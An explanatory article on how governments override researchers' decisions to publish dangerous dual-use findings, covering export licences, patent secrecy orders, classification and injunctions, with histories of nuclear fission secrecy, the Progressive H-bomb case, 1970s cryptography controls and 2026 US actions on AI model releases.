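# When governments override researchers over publishing dangerous findings

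## Who decides what is published, and how governments intervene

In most countries, and for most research, the people who make a finding also decide whether to publish it. Authors, universities, journals, conferences and company laboratories each apply their own rules, which is called self-governance. Governments sometimes override researchers, replacing their decision to publish or withhold a finding, either by legal force or by threatening their funding. Most overrides concern dual-use research, whose results can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. Governments have tried to override nuclear physicists since the 1940s, cryptographers since the 1970s, bird flu virologists from 2011 and, in 2026, AI companies.

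### From the laboratory to print

Suppose a university group, working with an AI company, trains a model that finds unknown flaws in the software of water-treatment plants and writes programs to exploit them. Utilities could use it to repair their systems, but an attacker could use it to shut off a city's water. The group could release any of four things: a paper on the method; the source code (the program text that people write and read); the model weights (the learned numbers that, with the code, let anyone who has them run the model); and access to the model through a website, with the weights kept on the company's machines.

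The authors decide first, and they have almost complete control at that stage because nobody else knows what they have found. They can drop the paper. If it describes an attack on software, they can instead leave out the step that makes the attack work, or warn the software's makers and wait for a fix. Their control depends on every co-author agreeing and on no rival group reaching the same result.

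The university is the next to decide. Many universities have committees that review work on pathogens or human subjects, and these committees can refuse permission for an experiment before there is any result to publish. There may be no committee with authority over a computing group's work. The funder also has influence through the terms of the grant, but once the experiment is over it can withhold little except the next grant. When the funder is a public agency, a threat to withhold money already counts as the government overriding the researchers.

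An editor or a conference chair can reject the paper, ask for cuts or send it to a security expert. By then several referees have read it, and the authors can submit a rejected manuscript to another journal or post it online.

The company's release board, the internal group that approves what leaves the firm, has more control because the company owns the model weights and may own the code. It can also hold employees to prepublication review, a duty or promise to submit a manuscript to a reviewer before publishing it. It can choose managed access as a middle option between full release and none, which gives sensitive material only to vetted people, under conditions.

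Apart from the authors and the company, each of these gatekeepers controls one route to the public and can do little about the others. A tenth journal can still publish a paper that nine others reject out of caution. Officials who want to withhold a finding therefore have reason to look for a measure that covers all the routes at once.

### The government's instruments

Governments have roughly six ways to intervene, and the mildest is a **request**. It needs no legal trigger and a researcher can decline it, but there is also no formal decision to appeal. How much pressure it carries depends largely on what else the official could do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government over the release of new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier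 and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls sank a planned order in May, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Although cooperation is voluntary, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) found companies under heavy pressure to cooperate. Requests that are really threats can be challenged in American courts. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles with reminders about prosecution. But the recipient has to prove the coercion, which is hard when the request was politely worded.

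A **funding condition** takes effect when the recipient signs the agreement, and it binds the recipient and, through them, the staff on the project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*, the official rule for American academic work under federal grants is that the government classifies research that poses a security threat and leaves the rest unrestricted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials increasingly restricted unclassified research through contract clauses and labels such as "sensitive but unclassified". Before signing, a university can negotiate a clause or refuse the grant. Afterwards, it can dispute the clause with the agency or go to court, where American judges have sometimes struck down conditions that reach beyond the funded project.

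Governments can require an **export licence** even from people who have never dealt with them. Licensing forbids an activity or release until an authority permits it. Export controls apply that rule to goods, software and technical information with military uses, and sending a file abroad counts as an export. American law also covers deemed exports, which are disclosures of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, even in a laboratory conversation. If the water-plant group has a doctoral student from abroad, it may need a licence to show him his own project's code. American universities usually avoid this requirement through an exemption for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

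Licence requirements usually come from an official list of controlled items, but the US Commerce Department can also write to a single company and tell it that it needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 (quoted in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). He barred Anthropic from providing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, on pain of civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

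A company or researcher under such a rule can apply for the licence, argue with the department, or claim that the item falls outside the controls. Their options in court are limited because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary procedure for judicial review of agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims.

The **patent secrecy order** is less well known, and the process starts when an inventor applies for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, covers two situations. If the government has a property interest in the invention, an agency head who thinks publication "might" harm national security notifies the Commissioner of Patents, who must order secrecy. If the invention is wholly private, the Commissioner shows the defence agencies any application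 whose publication he thinks might do harm. If an agency concludes that publication "would be detrimental", the Commissioner must again order secrecy, so the agency in effect makes the decision.

An order lasts one year, and the agency can have it renewed annually without limit. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Orders also cover disclosures outside the patent file. Anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention, or "material information" about it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, according to FindLaw's *35 U.S.C. § 186*. The inventor can also lose the invention and every claim against the government. So if the AI company filed a patent on the water-plant method, an order could stop the university's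 paper as well, but the Act would not apply if nobody had filed.

The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce or petition the patent office to cancel or loosen the order, but the office forwards such petitions to the defence agency for decision, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The office expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order and twenty to modify one or permit disclosure. The inventor can seek compensation once the patent would otherwise have been ready for approval. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay at most 75 percent of what its own head considers just, and the inventor has to sue for the rest.

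According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020, and rescinded 40. Most orders cover inventions with some government tie, whose owners may have little wish to challenge them. Orders on purely private inventors, which specialists call "John Doe" orders, made up 76 of the 674 new orders in the five years to 2024, and none of those imposed in 2024. In its commentary on the 2013 figures, the federation thought John Doe orders were especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, but knew of no inventor who had brought one.

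**Classification** carries heavier penalties but applies more narrowly. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorised official may classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the subject must fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" cannot be classified, though this protection depends on how officials interpret "clearly".

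Officials' power over the water-plant group's results depends on who funded the work. If the group worked alone, the order gives them no power over its results. If it worked under a defence contract and believed that a result needed classification, it would have to protect the result and send it to the agency, which would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it. People with authorised access may challenge a classification before an impartial official and appeal to an interagency panel. Those who signed secrecy agreements usually must also submit their work for prepublication review, often for life, and the challenge system does not cover that review. The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), against a former CIA officer who had published a book without clearance.

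Restricted Data, a category of nuclear weapons information, is the one large exception to the rule about government information, because it is secret from its creation, whoever creates it. Some people now propose research classification for AI, which would similarly make a defined kind of research result secret by law.

The last instrument is the **court injunction**, a judge's order that forbids named people to publish. It also binds anyone who knowingly helps them, including a journalist who never took a grant, signed a promise or filed a patent. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court. American courts generally expect defendants to obey while they appeal, and may punish them for publishing even if the order is later found unlawful. But the government has to sue first and prove its case before a judge. Under a licence rule or a secrecy order, researchers are barred from publishing from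 the start and must make the case for permission themselves. Officials will therefore often prefer those instruments, even though they are weaker than an injunction.

### The American presumption against prior restraint

An injunction is hard to win in the United States because it is the plainest form of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought freedom of the press meant the absence of such bans, so that people could print what they liked and answer for it afterwards. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that the threat of later punishment may discourage a speaker, but a prior restraint stops the speech at once, before any court has finished examining it.

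The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), about a state law that let judges close down scandalous newspapers. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four, but said that the government could still block publication in exceptional cases, such as wartime reports of the sailing dates of troop ships or the number and location of soldiers. Later judgments established a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint, which the government must overcome.

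*New York Times v. United States* (1971) tested the exception. The Nixon administration sought injunctions to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. The justices wrote nine separate opinions and agreed on no single test, but lawyers usually rely on Justice Stewart's. He would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Working instructions for building a weapon might meet that standard, though a secret history hardly could. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

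Courts review licensing schemes somewhat differently. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could require films to pass a censor, provided that the censor decided quickly, went to court to defend any refusal and carried the burden of proof there, and that the court then ruled promptly. The patent secrecy system, with its yearly renewals and petitions that go back to the agency, would probably not meet those conditions if a private inventor ever challenged it.

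### Paper, source code, weights and access

These protections apply to speech, and the four things the water-plant group might release do not all count equally as speech. The paper clearly counts because it passes ideas from one person to another, so the full presumption against a ban would apply to it.

Programmers read source code to learn how something works, and computers run it once it has been translated. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), federal appeals courts held that the First Amendment protects what code expresses, but they allowed the government's interest in what code does to weigh against that protection. An earlier ruling in the Bernstein encryption case had taken a similar view. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

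The argument for protecting weights is weaker. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour regulation of dangerous AI, think in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably protect training algorithms but probably not weights. Engineers write and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses billions of parameters one by one. Mark and Scher see the parameters as instructions for a machine, from which a human reader learns nothing. They compare weights to a skyscraper, which must meet the building code even though architects and builders communicate ideas through its plans. They also acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, so function and expression may be harder to separate than they are in a building. No binding precedent settles the question.

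Access to a model differs from other forms of release because the user receives answers and never holds the model. That makes it look more like a service than a publication. A company can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did with two models in a day, whereas nobody can recall a paper or downloaded weights. Access may not even count as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel for the department to treat providing access to a model as an export. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, discusses the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A government may thus have its weakest legal footing against papers, which it cannot recall, and a freer hand with access, the only form of release that the company could end by itself.

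### Britain, the European Union and Germany

In Britain, section 8 of the *Export Control Act 2002* protects research communication. The Secretary of State may not make a control order that prohibits or regulates "the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research", or the act of making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)". Under the next subsection, the Secretary of State also initially decides what is necessary, after considering the reasons for the control and the need to respect the freedom to carry on these activities. A court could review that decision.

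The *Export Control Order 2008* exempts transfers of technology that is in the public domain, that is the minimum necessary for a patent application, or that is shared in the course of basic scientific research. The British government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, limits the research exemption to dual-use technology, excludes anything on the military list, and withdraws the exemption where the end use, recipient or destination causes concern. It describes basic research as work "solely" for new knowledge, while Imperial College London's definition for its staff uses "principally". Much applied computer science would meet Imperial's definition but not the government's.

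Intending to publish research does not exempt it from export control. The University of Liverpool warns its researchers that a paper on controlled technology is not in the public domain until it is published, and that sending it to a referee abroad before then would require a licence. Imperial College London says that material is also not in the public domain if readers must register for it or if only certain people may have it. A group that shares its code only with fifty vetted engineers as a precaution may therefore stay under export control when a group that posts everything openly does not, although publishing deliberately to get round the controls might be a crime.

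The European Union gives research constitutional protection through Article 13 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which declares scientific research "free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, including the common export rules for dual-use goods. Article 52 permits limits on this freedom if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. A researcher contesting a licence requirement in the EU would mostly argue about proportionality, whereas an American researcher would argue about prior restraint.

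Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives research stronger written protection. Article 5(3) provides that "arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free", and unlike the guarantee of free expression in the same article, it has no clause letting parliament restrict research by ordinary statute. German courts have still found limits in other constitutional values, such as the protection of life and health. A German ministry that wanted to stop the water-plant paper would need a statutory power and would have to defend the ban as a fair balance between the researchers' freedom and the safety of the people who drink the water.

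## Nuclear secrets and the Progressive case

Physicists in the United States began keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, could split uranium atoms. This process, nuclear fission, releases a lot of energy. If it also released neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a power station or a bomb possible.

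Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Britain's leading physicists received him coolly because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found scientific secrecy alien.

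### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and said he might cable later to propose keeping results out of print. Szilard had no job and lacked the support of Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi had answered his first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" and did not mention the subject when he wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

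The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

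Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts but was willing to try.

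Joliot answered around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because a news service had already told the American press about the Washington group's neutrons. Szilard replied that those neutrons were a harmless side effect and that the group had since promised to cooperate. In his final cable, Joliot said he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

The US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter that an American had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. The cables that Weart found suggest that the press report prompted it. The French physicists later recalled several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. His team feared losing credit for their discoveries, and therefore funding for research on nuclear power, which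 they thought was much closer than a bomb. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

After the refusal, the Columbia group released its papers too. On 22 April *Nature* published a French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true average is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Official research followed in both countries. Almost everyone Szilard's circle had approached was willing to cooperate, but that did not stop Joliot's team from publishing.

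### The journals hold papers back

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while American journals kept publishing on it almost as before. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to address secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, since they had not yet made their names. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer replied that the scientists could censor themselves as they thought necessary.

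Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review*, in February 1940, to hold his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also just measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. This meant carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that a reactor using ordinary uranium needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", Szilard recalled. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, now asked for it too, and Fermi gave way.

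In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley physicists reported the first step of the same process without having seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a more regular system through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to a council meeting in April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. The council created a Reference Committee under L. P. Eisenhart to advise journals on papers in any field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. An editor who had doubts about a paper sent it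 to Breit, who usually mailed it to the other members and told the editor what they thought. A withheld paper went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish it eventually with its original date, so the authors would get credit.

Editors cooperated with this prepublication review, although they had no legal duty to submit papers and no official could compel them to. Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee, sat on the subcommittee, so Weart's description of the system as the work of physicists "with no government participation" is slightly too strong. The system remained nominally in force in June 1945, although the committee had little to review because most physicists had gone into war work. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

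### Did the carbon secret mislead Germany?

Weart suggested that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they gave it up as a moderator and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. They never had enough of it. Arvin Quist (2002) suggests the same in *Security Classification of Information*, and Mark and Scher quote him in their discussion of AI research. If the suggestion were true, it would be strong evidence that holding back a single paper can hinder an enemy's weapons programme.

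The German decision is usually traced to an experiment by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg in January 1941. They measured how far neutrons spread through graphite, the form of carbon used in reactors. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the traditional account, in which Bothe found a distance of about 35 centimetres instead of the correct value of about 50, and so thought graphite useless.

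*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the wartime reports and concludes instead that Bothe was wrong about carbon but largely right about the graphite he had. Physicists measure a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, here in millibarns, and a lower figure is better for a moderator. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for the best graphite that Siemens made in quantity and put carbon itself at 7.5, with an uncertainty of 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could work only up to 7.8. Using modern data, Park and colleagues corrected the figure for the Siemens graphite to about 7.7 and put pure carbon at about 3.2. Contamination, mainly by boron, explains the difference. The corrected figure for the graphite is barely below the limit, and a former student of Bothe's calculated in 1980 that a reactor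 built from it would have been impractically large.

The Germans learned about the boron in April 1941, when Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported it a few months after Bothe's experiment. In a February 1942 review, the German Army acknowledged the impurity but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Siemens had made its graphite from American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and later relied increasingly on dirtier coke made from coal. Coke of any kind was scarce because the steel industry needed it. The Army also wanted quick results, and handed the uranium work to the education ministry.

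The American result was less reliable than the traditional account suggests. Fermi's 1940 figure was 3.0 millibarns, very close to the modern value. But Park and colleagues think he almost certainly got it through experimental errors, since his commercial graphite was impure too. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi also burned graphite, examined its ash and found less than half the expected boron. The Americans solved the problem about a year later, when they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and obtained the highest wartime priority for making graphite from it.

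If the figure had appeared in 1940, German physicists might have suspected impurities sooner. But Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German programme, had already predicted 3 millibarns in 1939, and publication could not have provided clean coke, imports of which had ended about three months before Fermi's measurement. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, but Park and colleagues suspect he meant a heat treatment, which does not remove boron. Withholding the paper may have prolonged the confusion in Germany for some months, but there is little evidence that it decided the outcome.

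Park and colleagues deal only with Germany. Weart thought the figure could also have redirected Soviet, French and British physicists. The Soviets did not seriously consider carbon at first, and the French and British had settled on heavy water. If he was right about them, the secrecy also slowed countries that would soon be America's allies.

### Restricted Data

Government control gradually replaced voluntary restraint. In June 1940 the uranium work came under the new National Defense Research Committee, whose chief investigators had to sign secrecy pledges. The committee's scientific leaders also limited each researcher to the information needed for his own task. Quist thinks they did so partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The Army took over in June 1942 and applied the same rule more strictly in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

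After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have let basic scientific information circulate freely and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found it difficult to separate the two, and early in 1946 news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for tight control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore made nearly all information about atomic energy Restricted Data, including information about civilian power. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled this information, and nobody could see it without a security clearance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category and explicitly added weapon design to the definition.

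Restricted Data is "born secret", or "born classified", meaning it is protected without any official having to decide that it should be. The government decides only whether to release it. Congress accepted this because a new discovery might be so dangerous that it needed protection before any official had seen it.

A physicist working at home, with no clearance and no secret documents, could produce Restricted Data from published papers and her own calculations. In the 1960s, the government had two inexperienced physicists try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. It gave them security clearances first because their own ideas would be secret.

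The Act's ban on disclosure is narrower than its definition of Restricted Data. It applies to someone who passes on such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The government can also seek an injunction before the disclosure happens.

The Energy Department, which now runs the system, has softened the rule for private work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information fitting the definition is secret until the department's classification director decides. But if someone in the United States produced it without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must also publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *Privately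 generated restricted data* (2013) already required. This procedure fits awkwardly with the idea that information is born secret. If the physicist's notes are secret from the start, it is unclear what the Secretary's decision adds, and if they are not, the physicist may be free to publish until the Secretary acts.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 the government used the 1954 Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had drawn on unclassified sources to write the article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for the magazine. He and the editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

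The magazine itself alerted the government. On 27 February its managing editor, Samuel Day, had a copy of the article delivered to the Energy Department and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 1 March they asked the magazine not to publish it, and the next day they offered to help rewrite the secret passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told them it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the following day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article.

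Government lawyers argued that Morland's article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. They also argued that public facts could become secret again when combined, if the combination threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. On this view, a court should consider what the article would enable a reader to do, not just whether each fact was already available. The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the material and that other countries either had it or could get it.

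Both sides filed sworn statements from scientists. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, supported the government. He said that Morland had described the essential design and operation of such weapons, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew these concepts. The defendants filed a statement by Theodore Postol, who had used one of Bethe's articles as a source. The Secretaries of State and Defense added that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. A brief from outside the case suggested that the court appoint its own panel of experts, but Warren thought this would only add opinions to both sides.

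In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted the heavy presumption against prior restraint but found that the article contained vital concepts that were not publicly available. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might keep a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that do not work. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction in their equations, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

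Warren then reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, though a later court could correct him, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he likened publishing them to reporting on troops in wartime, which *Near v. Minnesota* had said the government could prevent.

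The judge decided that the Pentagon Papers ruling did not prevent him from blocking the Progressive article. He wrote that the Pentagon Papers were historical and that the government had given no convincing reason why they affected national security. Congress had also passed a law covering the information in the Progressive article, though he added that he would have been justified in blocking publication even without that law.

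Warren's reasoning has two weaknesses. In comparing the possible mistakes, he gave great weight to the size of the feared disaster and much less to its probability, an approach that could support a ban on almost anything with a conceivable link to nuclear war. He also relied on Justice Stewart's test of sure and immediate damage, and formally found that publication would meet it. Yet in the body of the opinion he wrote only that the article "could possibly" help another country move faster, and that country would still have had to build an industry.

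Warren did not want to decide the case. He believed the injunction would be the first of its kind against an American publication, and he knew many journalists feared a bad precedent if the case reached the Supreme Court. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an agreement out of court, warning that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day cause the same conflict. Warren offered both sides a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, which would try to agree on cuts within ten days. The parties did not settle, and he issued a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial.

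The magazine appealed. In September 1979, before the appeals court had ruled, another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together his own account of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped its case, since an injunction against *The Progressive* could no longer keep the material secret. On 1 October the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) with the single word "dismissed". The magazine printed Morland's article in November. The Supreme Court never heard the case, though many analysts had expected it to strike down the born-secret rule if it did.

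### Independent rediscovery

Therefore, no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for classification decisions. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a trial court's preliminary ruling does not bind them.

Warren also only partly tested the government's boldest argument, that officials could ban an article made up entirely of published facts. He did not have to decide that question, because he found that some of Morland's concepts were new to the public. He did stress that Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant facts and make the right guesses. This could support the government's case, because a skilled compiler tells readers something that scattered sources do not, but it also weakens the case, since a foreign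 weapons laboratory has people at least as skilled.

The law is even less clear for an author who never contacts the government. Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe publication would harm the United States, and by then officials had told them so by telephone and in person. Someone who worked out the same concepts alone and received no warning would have a better defence. The government would also have had little chance of getting an injunction before publication if Day had not sent it the manuscript.

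Warren's order covered the magazine's people and anyone working with them, but Hansen had done his own work and sent his letter elsewhere. To stop each new author, the government would have to learn of the work in time and sue again. The public would also learn from each suit that the author was probably right. Warren himself wrote that no correct description of the American design was public, and that Morland's account was more accurate than any earlier one. The Energy Department has a "no comment" policy to keep people with access to Restricted Data from confirming such accounts.

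## Cryptography research and export licences

Cryptography is the science of turning messages into a form that only the intended recipients can read. Until the 1970s, governments kept it largely to themselves. In the United States it was the responsibility of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects official communications and deciphers foreign ones. Then American academics began publishing new ciphers. The Atomic Energy Act made nuclear weapon design secret from its creation, but no statute did the same for cryptography, so officials who wanted to hold the work back had to rely on rules for arms exports, patents and research grants.

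In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key cryptography. In earlier systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other securely. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts those messages. Strangers can therefore communicate privately even if someone is tapping the line. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon turned the idea into a practical method, known as RSA.

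*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives several reasons why the NSA worried about published cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or notice weaknesses in the ones it was already reading. The research might also help them attack American codes, which stayed in service for decades. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes to last until 2030.

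### The 1977 letter

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium at Cornell University that included several papers on the new ciphers. One of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that the presentations could expose the IEEE and the authors to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The State Department's rules under that Act, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), required a licence to export munitions or technical data about them, and classed cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA.

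The IEEE went ahead, and the government took no action. The letter still affected who spoke. Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for his legal defence, though it would pay for a professor's, so his adviser presented the paper, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). Admiral Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

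Government lawyers doubted that Meyer's reading of the rules was constitutional. On 11 May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the President's science adviser that ITAR was an unconstitutional prior restraint where it covered cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed themselves. The opinion did not bind other agencies, and the department did not publish it. It became public in February 1980, when a House subcommittee included it in a hearing record. The State Department kept the licensing rules, and Justice Department lawyers were still defending them in court 17 years after the opinion.

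### Two secrecy orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was already banned from discussing his invention when the Office of Legal Counsel wrote its opinion. He had designed a device to keep intruders out of computers, with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, one of his students and the foundation received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. The order gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal.

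Davida had no practical way to comply. He first heard of the order by telephone, while several students waiting in his office listened. The department's secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who had asked for it, and he had included some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have drawn colleagues into the case. He also worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it.

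Davida's chancellor wrote to the head of the NSF, but the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story before an answer came, and newspapers across the country followed. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice cancelling the order. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Inman later called the order a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed, and blamed a system in which a middle-level employee could say no.

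Around the time of Davida's order, the NSA obtained another on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The scrambler's three inventors also protested publicly, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978. Inman admitted that his own staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and said the NSA's interest had probably helped to sell it.

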